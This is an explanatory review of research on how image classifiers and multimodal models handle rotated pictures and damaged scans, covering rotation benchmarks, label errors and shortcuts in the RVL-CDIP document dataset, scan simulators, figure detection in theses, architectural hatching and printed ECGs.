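In *Efficient Rotation Invariance in Deep Neural Networks through Artificial Mental Rotation*, Tuggener, Stadelmann and Schmidhuber (2023) tested networks on pictures rotated through the full circle in steps of two degrees. They masked every picture to a centred disc, in both training and testing, so that the corners could not reveal the rotation. They used ImageNet, Stanford Cars (photographs of car models) and Oxford Pet (cat and dog breeds). The networks in the table were trained only on upright pictures.

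| Test | Rotation | Upright accuracy | Rotated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues | random, up to 30° | 76.0% | 67.9% |
| ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues | worst of 31 angles up to 30° | 76.0% | 45.0% |
| ImageNet, Tuggener and colleagues | average over all angles | 73.0% | 50.1% |
| Oxford Pet, Tuggener and colleagues | average over all angles | 74.1% | 48.3% |
| Stanford Cars, Tuggener and colleagues | average over all angles | 86.7% | 16.5% |

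The second row counts a picture as correct only if the network classifies it correctly at every angle tested. The network classified about 31 percent of the pictures correctly when upright but incorrectly at one or more other angles. These angles did not form a single range, so a network could misclassify a picture at one tilt and classify it correctly at a larger one. The first row is a better guide to average accuracy in ordinary use, because people don't choose the worst angle when they feed a scanner. The second row shows that the same picture can receive different labels if it is scanned twice at different angles.

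Rotation reduced accuracy far more for cars than for pets. Most of the car networks failed almost completely beyond about 20 degrees. Photographs nearly always show cars with their wheels level, whereas a dog may lie down or tilt its head, so the pet pictures already contained some variety of angle. On ImageNet, accuracy was lowest at 135 and 225 degrees rather than at 180. A likely reason is that rotating an image by 135 or 225 degrees makes its horizontal and vertical lines diagonal, while rotating it by 180 degrees does not.

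Transformers have a different weakness. They cut an image into patches and attach a position code to each, and rotating the image moves its content into patches with different codes. Santomauro, Portinale and Leonardi (2026), in *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations*, trained small transformers on upright images and tested them on rotated ones. With the usual learned position codes, accuracy on printed digits was 66.3 percent at 15 degrees, 34.4 percent at 30 and 12.0 percent at 45, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing. On FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, accuracy fell from 76.7 percent at 5 degrees to 58.2 percent at 15.

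Codes based on how much the patches resemble one another did better at small angles, with 86.2 percent accuracy on the digits at 15 degrees, but worse on clothing at 30 degrees, with 23.8 percent against 32.8 percent. Santomauro and colleagues also prove that, for small angles, these codes change by at most a constant times the angle. They do not estimate the constant, so the proof cannot be used to predict the angle at which accuracy will collapse. The digits came from a single style of font and were always nearly centred, so learning to classify them required little flexibility. Accuracy did not fall this fast for larger transformers trained on varied photographs. The one that Tuggener and colleagues tested on ImageNet fell from 69.1 percent to an average of 45.9 percent over the full circle of rotations, much like the convolutional networks.

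### Asking a model which way up a picture is

Multimodal models accept pictures and text and answer in words. If such a model could tell that a scan was sideways, it could ask for a correction or account for the rotation. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) showed models photographs of people and landscapes in four orientations and asked them to choose the angle from a list. Angles are measured counter-clockwise, and the scores are for a set of 50 photographs without extra hints.

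| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| o3 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

GPT-5 averaged 0.50 on the sideways pictures, the score a model would get by always recognizing that a picture is sideways but guessing the direction at random. When Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4o only whether a picture had been turned clockwise or counter-clockwise, it answered "counter-clockwise" more than 80 percent of the time, whichever way the picture had been turned. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers discarded photographs that two or more of their three human judges got wrong, but that can't account for a gap of 40 points or more.

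Extra training only partly helped. Niu and colleagues trained the Qwen model on 1,000 other photographs in all four orientations, and its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose from almost zero to about 0.8. But whenever its accuracy at either 90 or 270 degrees rose, its accuracy at the other fell.

All these models have successors, and at least one, GPT-5.2, still had trouble identifying the direction of a turn. *RotBench* used quarter turns, but a small test in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 two images of an object that differed by a 15-degree turn. The model named the direction correctly in only one condition. Most of the turns were in three dimensions, but it also failed on the flat clockwise and counter-clockwise turns, the kind a scanner produces.

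A model that cannot name the angle of a turned image may still recognise its content, such as an upside-down dog. Text is riskier, because a page that reads "16" shows "91" when it is upside down, and a model that reads it accurately then reports the wrong number. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, tested nine fairly small models on 342 strings that stay readable after a half turn. Six of the models read over 93 percent of the strings correctly in either orientation. When the researchers showed only the original and asked how it would read after a half turn, the best of the nine got 6 percent right. Instructions to work through the turn in steps made no consistent difference. Even when the models received the strings as plain text, they were much worse at predicting the result of the turn than at reading. It is therefore better to turn an upside-down page with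 software than to tell such a model that the page is upside down.

### Training on rotated pictures

The simplest remedy is to augment the training data with random rotations, but this can lower accuracy on upright pictures. Engstrom and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures with random rotations of up to 30 degrees and random shifts. Accuracy on rotated pictures rose from 67.9 to 69.3 percent, while accuracy on upright pictures fell from 76.0 to 66.0 percent. With results like these, an office whose scans are mostly straight would lose accuracy overall.

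The augmented network did better on rotated pictures than on upright ones. Nearly every training picture had been resampled and had some black along its edges, so clean upright pictures had become unusual. Tuggener and colleagues did not see this reversal with their discs, which have no corners. Their ResNets scored 67.4 percent on upright pictures and 66.4 percent on rotated ones after training on rotations through the full circle. Ordinary training had given 74.6 and 50.7 percent, so training on rotations raised accuracy on rotated pictures by about 16 points and lowered it on upright ones by about 7.

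The loss in upright accuracy is avoidable. In another version, Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random transformations of each training picture and trained on the one the network handled worst. Upright accuracy was 76.1 percent, slightly higher than with ordinary training, and accuracy under random rotation was 73.7 percent. The network had the same architecture as before, so a lack of capacity can't explain the 10-point loss under plain augmentation. Training took roughly six times as long because the network had to evaluate all ten candidates before learning from one.

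Rotation can also make labels wrong. A 6 looks like a 9 after a half turn, although it stays recognisable when tilted by up to 30 degrees. If every 9 were an exact upside-down 6, the best possible classifier trained and tested on all angles would be right on half of the 6s and 9s and on all the other digits, for an accuracy of 90 percent. A ResNet-18 that Tuggener and colleagues trained this way reached 97.8 percent on rotated handwritten digits, so most handwritten 6s and 9s must differ by more than a half turn. For instance, many writers give the 9 a straight stem. Printed 6s and 9s may not differ in this way. Among the capital letters on the Offenburg exams, M and W can be confused after a rotation of 180 degrees, and N and Z after 90, but not within the 10 degrees that Grabowski used.

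### Networks that expect rotation

A network can apply each filter in several orientations instead of learning every angle from examples. In the earlier example, the vertical-edge filter gave 3 on the upright patch and 0 after a quarter turn. Four copies of that filter, each turned by another 90 degrees, give 3, 0, −3 and 0 on the upright patch. If the patch turns by 90 degrees, the same four numbers appear in a different order, and their maximum is still 3. The network can keep only the maximum, which quarter turns don't change, or also keep the order so that it can pass the orientation to later layers.

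The quarter turns are exact because they map the pixel grid onto itself. Finer angles need interpolated filters and more copies, and Tuggener and colleagues object that memory use grows in proportion to the number of angles. For this reason, researchers have mostly tried such designs on small images. On rotated handwritten digits, four of them scored between 97.7 and 98.9 percent, while a ResNet-18 with ordinary training scored 48 percent. Plain augmentation scored 97.8 percent, so digits give little reason to prefer the special designs. These designs also remove orientation even when the task needs it, such as sorting arrows into "left" and "right" or telling printed 6s from 9s.

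### Finding the angle and turning the picture back

The remaining approach corrects the image before classification, as the denoiser did for the ballot bubbles. Tuggener and colleagues call their version artificial mental rotation, after the psychological theory that people turn objects in their minds to recognise them. They start with a classifier trained on upright pictures and leave its parameters unchanged. A small additional network uses the classifier's internal features from five depths to predict one of 360 angles. It needs no hand-made labels, because the training program rotates upright pictures by known random angles and trains the network to predict them. In use, the classifier processes the picture once to provide features for the angle prediction, software rotates the picture upright, and the classifier then processes the corrected picture.

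On ImageNet, the three ResNets with this correction scored 73.3 percent on rotated pictures and 72.8 percent on upright ones. Both scores were higher than those with augmentation, and the correction lowered upright accuracy by less than 2 points. It requires a second pass through the network for every picture.

An angle estimator trained on software rotations might learn to recognise the traces of interpolation instead of the content. To test this, Tuggener and colleagues printed seven ImageNet pictures on an office printer, turned each print by hand in steps of 30 degrees and photographed it with a digital camera at twelve angles. ResNet-50 classified 57 percent of the 84 photographs correctly without angle correction and 96 percent (81 photographs) with it. No software had rotated the prints, so the estimator must have used their content.

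The 96 percent figure is a poor measure of accuracy on printed photographs. The same network scores only about 77 percent on upright digital ImageNet pictures, so the seven pictures must have been easier than average. Twelve photographs of one print are also not independent trials. Even if the method had succeeded on all seven pictures, a true failure rate of one picture in three would still be compatible with the result at the usual 95 percent level. The test also used only one printer and one camera, and included no tilts between 0 and 30 degrees. It can't separate the effect of printing from that of rotation because there are no scores for the seven original files.

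Angle correction also works with classifiers that a developer cannot retrain. In *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images*, Apte, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2019) found that Google's labelling service returned different labels for street photographs after they were rotated. They trained a ResNet-50 to estimate the angle, and the service returned mostly the original labels for 100 test photographs once their rotation was corrected. The estimator sometimes left a picture exactly upside down, so they ran each corrected picture through it a second time.

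Apte and colleagues attribute these half-turn errors to the features that the network used. One of those features may have been the black padding around their rotated pictures. The outline of an oblong picture shows its angle except for a half turn, the one ambiguity the estimator had trouble with. If the estimator relied on the padding, it would be less accurate on photographs without a visible edge, and its results would poorly predict its accuracy on scans cropped to the picture.

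For multimodal models, Niu and colleagues found a remedy that needs no training. They turned each picture to all four orientations, asked the model how far each version was rotated, subtracted the added angle from each answer and took a majority vote on the results. Whatever the starting angle, one version is upright and one is upside down, and GPT-4o was fairly reliable on both. Its accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.86 at 270 degrees and from 0.65 to 0.88 at 90, and fell slightly at 0 and 180. The method takes four queries per picture and can only return multiples of 90 degrees.

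The spacing of the angles limits other estimators too. *Seeing Straight* (2025) describes a classifier for document pages that chooses among 4 or 12 orientations. Even with 12, the nearest choice can be up to 15 degrees off, so the classifier can set a page upright but can't remove its skew.

### When most pictures are already upright

Correction does harm when it turns a picture that was already upright. Suppose an estimator corrects 95 percent of turned pictures and wrongly turns 2 percent of upright ones. If 100 pictures in 1,000 are turned, it corrects 95 and wrongly turns 18. If only 10 are turned, it corrects 9 or 10 and wrongly turns about 20.

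Tuggener and colleagues calculated that angle correction improved their ResNets' overall accuracy on ImageNet once about 7.5 percent of the pictures were rotated, and augmentation once about 30 percent were. These figures assume that all rotation angles are equally likely. A skew of a degree or two reduces accuracy much less, so a larger share of pictures would have to be skewed to justify either method.

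Some methods search for the best angle instead of estimating it directly. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) uses large pretrained models to find the most typical-looking version of an image, without retraining the classifier. *Rotation-Robust Regression with Convolutional Model Trees* (2026) tries several angles and keeps the one at which the classifier is most confident. On handwritten digits, this helped greatly at extreme rotations but reduced accuracy on upright digits, because a wrong angle sometimes produced the highest confidence. The suggested fix is to favour zero degrees unless another angle raises confidence by a clear margin.

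*Institutional Books* (2026) describes applying a similar rule to 16.7 million illustrations and charts from digitised books. Most were already upright, so the program turned a picture only if its classifier gave one orientation a probability of at least 0.99. It turned 1,612,624 pictures, just under 10 percent. The developers chose the threshold by looking through results and accepted that some sideways pictures would stay sideways.

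## Scanned office documents

Page classification sorts images of whole pages by type, such as letter, invoice or résumé. An office that digitises its paper files needs this step before it can index or route them. A page gives a classifier more information than a ballot bubble does, through its layout, typefaces and words. Some classifiers use only the image. Others first run optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of text into text, and then classify the words, often together with their positions on the page.

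Most published results come from one collection, RVL-CDIP, from 2015. It holds 400,000 greyscale pages in 16 categories of equal size, including memos, budgets, questionnaires, handwritten notes and file folders. Researchers train classifiers on 320,000 of the pages and run the final test on another 40,000. The pages come from roughly seven million documents that American tobacco companies made public through litigation. Nearly all are scans of paper, dating from about the 1950s to 2006.

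A classifier trained on RVL-CDIP has therefore learned from printed and scanned pages. It may still fail on pages with different damage or none.

### What an RVL-CDIP score measures

Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found that about 10.5 percent of the dataset's labels were wrong, and they argue that the highest published accuracy, 98.8 percent, does not mean the task is nearly solved. Seven volunteers spent about two years comparing every page with written definitions of the categories, which the original release had lacked. Roughly half of the mislabeled pages fitted none of the 16 categories, and most of the rest belonged in a different one. Error rates ranged from 1.5 percent for résumés to 31.3 percent for letters, which are often confused with memos in the archive. The boundary between letters and memos is unclear even under the new definitions, so other reviewers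 might arrive at a somewhat different total.

Any model that scores 98.8 percent on this test must reproduce most of its wrong labels. Of the 40,000 test pages, 3,677 have a wrong label, not counting pages that fit more than one category. The best model's answers differed from the labels on about 480 pages, which gives it a score of 98.8 percent. Even if all 480 of those pages were mislabeled, the model still gave the wrong label on about 3,200 others, or 87 percent of the mislabeled pages.

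A model can predict errors on unfamiliar pages partly from the codes stamped on them. The companies numbered their documents for the litigation, and about 92 percent of RVL-CDIP pages carry such a code. Pages with neighbouring numbers tend to share a label, whether it is right or wrong. A program given only features of the code, such as its position, length and leading digits, matched the label 69 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for guessing.

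When Larson and Leach painted over the codes on the test pages, the accuracy of seven image classifiers fell by 3.1 to 4.8 points. The drop was 11.6 to 18.3 points on pages that fitted no category, fitted several or remained doubtful, and 2.2 to 3.6 points on the rest. Four image models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP did slightly better without the codes, so the pages themselves had not become harder to recognise. Any distortion that makes the code illegible can therefore lower a trained classifier's accuracy without hiding what kind of page it is.

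Repetition also inflates the scores. For 35.2 percent of the test pages, the training set contains either another scan of the same page or the same template with different entries. Among product specifications, the figure is 82.2 percent. Trained models were 1.8 to 4.2 points less accurate on the remaining pages, but some of that drop came from wrong labels, which are more common on those pages.

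These defects partly offset each other. Larson and Leach corrected the labels, removed the codes, left out the repeated test pages and retrained the models. ResNet-50 then scored 92.1 percent, up from 90.9, and LayoutLMv3, which uses words, positions and the image, scored 96.5 percent, up from 94.8. An RVL-CDIP score is therefore a rough but usable estimate of accuracy on English-language tobacco-industry scans. It cannot rank two models that differ by half a point, and it doesn't measure how well either would do on another company's documents.

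Scores from classifiers that use text also depend on the OCR software. RVL-CDIP comes without text, so each research team produces its own. Larson and Leach trained identical models on the output of two programs, the free Tesseract and Amazon's Textract, and accuracy was 4.1 to 8.3 points higher with Textract. On handwritten pages, the two programs agreed on only 9 percent of the words. Scan damage can therefore cause classification errors by introducing mistakes into the OCR text.

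### Twenty-one synthetic distortions

*Are Deep Models Robust against Real Distortions?* (Saifullah, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2022) introduced RVL-CDIP-D, a distorted copy of the RVL-CDIP test set modeled on ImageNet-C, a similar test for everyday photographs. Software applied 21 distortions at five levels of severity to each of the 40,000 test pages, which gave 4.2 million images. The distortions included blur, noise, low contrast, compression, tilt, curled paper, and imitations of spreading or missing ink. None of the eight networks tested is recent, and all used only the image.

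The researchers kept the distortions out of training. They measured robustness by mean corruption error (mCE), with AlexNet, an early convolutional network, as the baseline. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate on undistorted pages, at 91.0 and 90.4 percent, but their mCEs were 65 and 94. EfficientNet-B4, the most robust of the eight, was 92.6 percent accurate on undistorted pages and had an mCE of 56.

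The table gives error rates in percent, averaged over the five severities. The figures for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on distorted pages are approximate, because they come from multiplying published ratios by AlexNet's rounded error.

| Distortion | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| Multiscale noise (worn paper) | 45 | 25 | 72 |
| Fibrous noise (paper texture) | 29 | 16 | 52 |
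| Contrast | 37 | 22 | 38 |
| Motion blur | 24 | 11 | 20 |
| Rotation, shift and shear | 25 | 21 | 19 |
| Ink blotches | 23 | 18 | 15 |
| JPEG compression | 12 | 9 | 10 |

Saifullah and colleagues say accuracy fell from about 90 to about 40 percent in the worst cases, but ResNet-50 averaged only about 28 percent under multiscale noise. Its mCE was about 29 points worse than VGG-16's, though the gap shrinks to about 19 points without the two paper textures. ResNet-50 also made slightly fewer mistakes than VGG-16 on tilted and blotched pages, so an office with crooked pages on clean paper might reasonably choose ResNet-50.

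JPEG compression did almost no harm, perhaps because shrinking a page to the classifier's input size averages away much of the detail that compression would damage. Larger-scale paper texture survives the shrinking.

Saifullah and colleagues also report that the drop in accuracy for some networks was 300 to 450 percent of AlexNet's. This ratio can be large even when a network loses little accuracy, because AlexNet's error hardly changed under several distortions. If AlexNet's error rises by 0.2 percentage points and ResNet-50's by 0.8, the ratio is 400 percent, but ResNet-50 misclassifies fewer than one additional page in a hundred. The error rates in the table are a better measure of the damage.

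The same comparison on Tobacco3482, a smaller collection from the same archive, gave an mCE of 49 for VGG-16 and 105 for ResNet-50. This evidence is only partly independent, because the researchers started from the networks already trained on RVL-CDIP.

The severity levels in RVL-CDIP-D do not come from measurements of printers or scanners, so its averages can't predict the loss in a real office. For example, Larson and Leach measured a median tilt of only 0.44 degrees in the text of Tobacco3482, so a test that turned every page by several degrees would exaggerate the ordinary effect of skew. The original pages in RVL-CDIP-D were also scans already, which means each test image has synthetic damage on top of real damage, unlike a new scan of a clean page.

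### Old scans and newer documents

A company that trains a classifier on its old archive may later use it on PDFs that have never been on paper, which reverses the usual shift from clean files to scans. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers*, Larson, Lim and colleagues (2022) collected 1,002 mostly newer documents from a public repository and web searches to make a set called RVL-CDIP-N. The set covers 12 of RVL-CDIP's 16 categories, and more than half of its documents had never been printed. The researchers accepted only clear examples, converted them to greyscale and scaled them to match RVL-CDIP.

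A second version of the set has scanner-like noise added with Augraphy. If accuracy fell because the newer pages lacked scan noise, adding noise should have reversed the drop.

| Classifier | Old scans | Newer documents | Newer documents with simulated scan noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.559 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.871 | 0.602 | 0.594 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.900 | 0.598 | 0.606 |
| VGG-16 | 0.905 | 0.668 | 0.650 |
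| DiT | 0.933 | 0.786 | 0.706 |
| LayoutLMv2 | 0.887 | 0.556 | 0.563 |

Five of the six changed by less than 2 points, some up and some down. DiT, a transformer first trained on unlabelled pages from the tobacco archive, lost 8 points. Missing scan noise was evidently not the main cause, unless Augraphy's noise differed too much from the old scanners' noise to help. The experiment can't tell these explanations apart because it has no real scans of the newer documents. Printing and scanning the 1,002 pages would have settled this fairly cheaply.

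The newer documents weren't intrinsically hard to classify. In tests by Larson and Leach, SigLIP 2, a general model that matches pictures with captions, classified 93.1 percent of them correctly without any training on RVL-CDIP. It classified only 54.0 percent of the old test set correctly, partly because some categories mix several kinds of document, such as "résumé", which includes business cards.

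Much of the loss came from the training labels. Larson and Leach trained classifiers on the original labels and on the corrected ones, then tested both on the newer documents. With the corrected labels, ResNet-50 rose from 66.6 to 78.1 percent and DiT from 71.2 to 86.9. LayoutLMv3 rose from 83.7 to 97.2 percent, mainly because it learned to recognise handwritten pages. It classified between 16 and 31 percent of these correctly in three training runs on the original labels, and 93 percent after training on the corrected ones.

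For LayoutLMv3, this removed nearly all of the accuracy gap between old and new documents. The image classifiers were still 9 to 20 points less accurate on the new documents. This remaining gap is better evidence of a visual shift than the original gap was, but it still combines the effects of scan quality with those of changes in typefaces, layout and subject.

The confidence scores also suggest that image classifiers depend on the look of the old scans. Larson and colleagues had also collected RVL-CDIP-O, a set of newer documents that belong to none of the 16 categories, such as sheet music and court filings. A useful classifier would give these lower confidence than pages that fit a category. Larson and Leach measured the chance that a random page that fits a category receives higher confidence than a random page from RVL-CDIP-O. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not separate the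 two groups.

For five convolutional networks, the chance was between 0.84 and 0.93 when the valid pages were old scans, but only between 0.59 and 0.67 when they were newer documents. For three classifiers that used words, with or without their positions, but not the image, it changed by at most 0.03. The image networks had apparently learned to be confident about pages that look like tobacco-archive scans. An office therefore can't rely on low confidence to pick out pages for a human to check. With a threshold that kept 95 percent of the valid newer pages, even the best of thirteen trained models accepted 59.5 percent of the pages that fitted no category.

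### How Augraphy builds a damaged page

Augraphy, the simulator by Groleau and colleagues, applies its ink, paper and later effects in the order they would happen to a real page. It first uses edge detection to extract the text and other foreground from a clean image. The ink effects change only this extracted layer.

The program prepares the paper separately from the ink. It picks an image of a paper surface from a folder and crops it to the size of the page, then blends the ink layer onto it to simulate printing. It applies the remaining effects to the combined image, so a fold bends the text and the paper together.

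The order of the distortions matters because different defects affect different layers of the image. A nearly empty cartridge fades the letters but doesn't change the colour of the paper. A program that faded the finished image would also lighten the paper, and a classifier could learn to associate faint text with pale paper.

The probabilities a developer sets for the effects determine how damaged the training pages look. If each of the 26 effects had an independent one-in-ten chance of appearing on a page, the average page would receive 2.6 effects, and about 6 percent of pages would be unchanged. If each chance were one in two, the average would rise to 13 effects, and almost no pages would be unchanged. The default settings are not based on counts of damage in a real archive, so developers have to decide whether the mixture of effects suits their own scans.

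Groleau and colleagues tested whether training on Augraphy's output helps with real damage, but they trained a denoiser for document pages rather than a classifier. They used the software to overlay 6,202 pages from 600 documents onto 300 paper textures, then cut ten squares of 400 × 400 pixels from each page for training. They tested the denoiser on real sheets of paper that they had damaged by hand.

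On the real sheets, the denoiser reached a structural similarity of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match with the clean page. It removed much of the blur, lines and watercolour, which shows that some of the training carried over to real paper, but it also thickened the letters' strokes, making them look bold. Groleau and colleagues give no score for the damaged pages before cleaning or for a denoiser trained on simpler noise, so the result doesn't show how much the training improved the pages.

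They also tested existing software on simulated damage. Tesseract's word accuracy fell by an average of 52 percent on 15 pages damaged with Augraphy. Three commercial face detectors found between 49 and 60 percent of faces in damaged photographs, and a free detector found 4.5 percent. These tests included no real scans, and an unrealistically harsh simulator could produce equally large losses.

Larson and Leach replaced Social Security numbers and other private details in RVL-CDIP with invented ones, and used one Augraphy effect to add broken ink lines so that the new text would not look too clean beside the old. A DiT classifier gave 445 résumés the same labels after these changes as before. The labels also stayed the same when black rectangles covered the details, so this test is weak evidence that the ink looked realistic.

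### Finding figures in scanned theses

*ScanBank* (Kahu, Fox and colleagues, 2021) used simulated scans for training and real ones for testing. The task was to draw a box around every figure and table on a page, which is object detection rather than page classification. An existing system, DeepFigures, did this well on modern research papers but poorly on old theses. University libraries had scanned many of those theses from typewritten copies, some with drawings cut out and pasted in.

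DeepFigures could learn from a very large number of papers because its developers labeled them automatically. They took the LaTeX source of papers from the arXiv preprint server and compiled each one twice, once normally and once with a visible box around every figure. Subtracting one version from the other left only the boxes, which gave the exact position of each figure.

Kahu and colleagues kept these labels and made the papers look like scanned theses. Some of their changes distorted the finished page image, and others altered the font size and layout in the LaTeX source. A filter on a finished image can add noise or tilt the text, but it can't easily give the text the spacing of a typewritten thesis. When a change to the image moved a figure, the software moved the figure's box to match.

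For real examples, the researchers sampled 70 Massachusetts Institute of Technology theses from before 1990, all scanned from paper. Human labellers drew boxes around roughly 3,300 figures and tables across the 10,182 pages. A YOLOv5 detector trained on these pages outperformed the freely available systems by a considerable margin. This result supports training on real scans, but the detector also used a different network from DeepFigures, so the whole margin can't be attributed to the scans.

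The seventy theses contain more than ten thousand pages but provide few independent examples, because pages from the same thesis share a typewriter, a scanner and an author's habits. Sampling at most one thesis per degree level from each department limited this problem. A detector trained on these theses might still do worse on theses from a library with different equipment.

### Simulated scans compared with real ones

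The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same system on simulated and real scans, but few researchers do this. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) describes such a comparison for document question answering rather than classification. The system had to find a passage in a PDF, calculate a number from it and name the passage that justified the answer.

The developers had built their system on clean digital PDFs. The contest's final test used low-resolution scans with a diagonal watermark, and the system failed on them. To find out why, the developers turned 217 clean validation documents into imitation scans. They rendered each page in grey at 72 dots per inch, the same resolution as the test pages, added a watermark and a header, and saved it as a JPEG. They did not add tilt, blur, ink spread or scanner noise.

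When Tesseract read the documents, the share of correct answers fell from 82.5 percent on the clean files to 24.4 percent on the imitation scans. The system also named no passages correctly, because Tesseract garbled the short codes that identified them. On the real test, the system answered only 2.5 percent of the questions correctly.

The developers measured the quality of the recovered text by the share of very common words, such as "the" and "of". Garbled text contains fewer of them, so the measure needs no correct transcription for comparison. In the median document, the share was 0.349 for the clean files, 0.237 for the imitation scans and 0.153 for the real ones. By this measure, the simulation reproduced a little over half of the damage:

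```
(0.349 − 0.237) / (0.349 − 0.153) = 0.112 / 0.196 ≈ 57 percent
```

The gap between simulated and real scans was wider when a better transcriber, a multimodal model, replaced Tesseract. The system then answered 75.6 percent of the questions correctly on the simulated scans, but only 17.6 percent on the real ones. A developer who tested only on simulated scans would have greatly overestimated the system's accuracy on real ones.

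Scan quality doesn't explain the whole difference. The real test documents were longer, with about four times as many passages, and their passage codes followed no pattern that a reader could use to repair a damaged character. Documents can also differ in their share of common words before scanning. A clean comparison would use the same documents in all three forms. The scans were readable enough for the best team in the contest to reach 85 percent on them.

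Page classification is probably more tolerant of such damage, because a page can lose many words and still look like an invoice, while one wrong digit ruins a numerical answer. Changing the OCR program on RVL-CDIP shifted results by 4 to 8 points, far less than the losses here. The simulator's omissions still matter for both tasks, because a classifier trained only on mild damage has no examples of severe damage.

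### Scan noise on architectural drawings

Architects mark brick, concrete and insulation with hatching, a pattern of repeated lines, and explain the patterns in a legend on the sheet. Kuklev (2026), in *What Survives on Real Drawings*, tested methods that match each piece of wall to the right pattern in the legend. This is classification with classes that change from sheet to sheet. The sheets combined real floor plans with computer-drawn hatching.

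Three of the methods were small convolutional networks trained on clean drawings of this kind. The others were not trained on such drawings. One was a simulation of the fruit fly's visual system, tuned to predict motion and then left unchanged. Another used only the brightness signals that entered this simulation as the image moved. A third combined simple pixel statistics with Gabor filters, which measure the direction and spacing of lines. DINOv2-S is a general image model trained on photographs.

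| Method | Clean | Simulated scan noise | Thickened strokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network, 5,900 parameters | 0.966 | 0.887 | 0.798 |
| Trained network, 18,700 parameters | 0.966 | 0.778 | 0.790 |
| Trained network, 92,700 parameters | 0.968 | 0.843 | 0.792 |
| Fly vision model | 0.857 | 0.826 | 0.789 |
| Brightness signals only | 0.891 | 0.888 | 0.825 |
| Gabor filters and pixel statistics | 0.841 | 0.845 | 0.786 |
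| DINOv2-S | 0.785 | 0.706 | 0.763 |

The trained networks were clearly best on clean drawings, but simulated scan noise removed their lead over the brightness signals. Thickening the strokes, which resembles the ink spread that causes dot gain, lowered each trained network's score by about 17 points. The networks had presumably learned exact line widths from the clean drawings they were trained on, which helped until the widths changed. The Gabor filters did slightly better with scan noise, but the difference was too small to matter.

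Scan noise and thicker strokes affected the methods differently, which a single "scan" setting would have missed. DINOv2-S lost 8 points to scan noise but only 2 to thicker strokes, while the brightness signals lost almost nothing to scan noise and nearly 7 points to thicker strokes.

The middle-sized network lost 19 points to scan noise, more than either the smaller or the larger one, so size alone doesn't explain the results. Kuklev reports in one place that the trained networks' figures come from one training run and in another that they come from three, which makes the differences between the networks hard to judge. The comparison also includes no network trained on noisy or thickened drawings, and this ordinary augmentation might have preserved much of the trained networks' lead.

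Kuklev's experiments on real building plans tested wall segmentation, which means marking the parts of a plan that are wall, rather than classification of a sheet or a pattern. Average precision measures how well a program ranks true wall above everything else, with 1 being perfect. On 14 production sheets, a fly model with 1,876 trainable parameters reached an average precision of 0.505, and a convolutional network with about 200 times as many parameters reached 0.415.

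The less specialised method's better result on real documents is weak evidence about scanning. The reference answers came from filled shapes in the original PDF files, so these sheets were evidently digital drawings, not scans. Those shapes also left out walls drawn only as lines, so programs were penalised for finding them. When Kuklev used fuller reference answers from the architects' design files, the convolutional network outscored a larger fly model, 0.844 to 0.778.

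## Electrocardiograms printed on paper

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Diagnostic software usually takes it as a digital signal, a list of voltages measured hundreds of times a second, but many hospitals have only a picture of the trace. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Transfer Learning for Paper ECG Recognition*, note that ECG machines and archives often save only a report or an image and discard or overwrite the signal. Doctors are also used to paper, and a printout may be the only way to get a recording out of a manufacturer's closed system. Reyna, Deepanshi and colleagues (2024), in *ECG-Image-Database*, cite an estimate that billions of ECGs exist on paper, on microfilm or as scanned images.

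A network can classify a printed ECG directly from its image, or software can first recover the signal (digitisation) and pass it to a program that reads signals. Sangha, Mortazavi and colleagues (2022), in *Automated multilabel diagnosis on electrocardiographic images and signals*, used both images and signals and allowed one ECG to have several diagnoses.

### Twelve traces on a grid

A standard ECG uses ten electrodes to produce twelve traces, called leads, which show the heart from different directions. *ECG-Image-Kit* (Shivashankara, Deepanshi and colleagues, 2023) describes the most common page layout as three rows of four leads, with 2.5 seconds of each lead, above a ten-second strip of a single lead. The paper normally moves at 25 millimetres per second, and the trace rises 10 millimetres per millivolt. Each 1-millimetre square of the printed grid is therefore 0.04 seconds wide and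 0.1 millivolts high.

A classifier must either read this scale from the page or assume it. *Digitizing Paper ECGs at Scale* (Stenhede, Bjørnstad and Ranjbar, 2025) uses test pages from Akershus University Hospital in Norway, which prints at 50 millimetres per second, so heartbeats are twice as far apart as at the usual speed. A classifier that assumed the usual speed would read a heart rate of 80 beats a minute as 40. Similarly, some pages arrange the leads in six rows of two, and a network that identifies leads by their position would confuse them.

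Skew changes the apparent voltage. At the usual paper speed, 2.5 seconds of one lead is 62.5 millimetres long. A one-degree tilt raises one end by 62.5 × tan(1°) ≈ 1.1 millimetres relative to the other, which adds a false drift of 0.11 millivolts unless corrected.

Line thickness affects digitisation too. *Combining Hough Transform and Deep Learning Approaches to Reconstruct ECG Signals* (Krones, Walker and colleagues, 2024) takes the average height of the trace's pixels in each column of the image as the voltage. Line thickness doesn't change this average on a flat stretch, but at the tip of a narrow spike the rising and falling strokes share a column. If they fill it from 0 to 1 millivolt, the average is only 0.5. The thicker the line, the further down the spike the strokes merge, which is probably why the method sometimes missed peaks.

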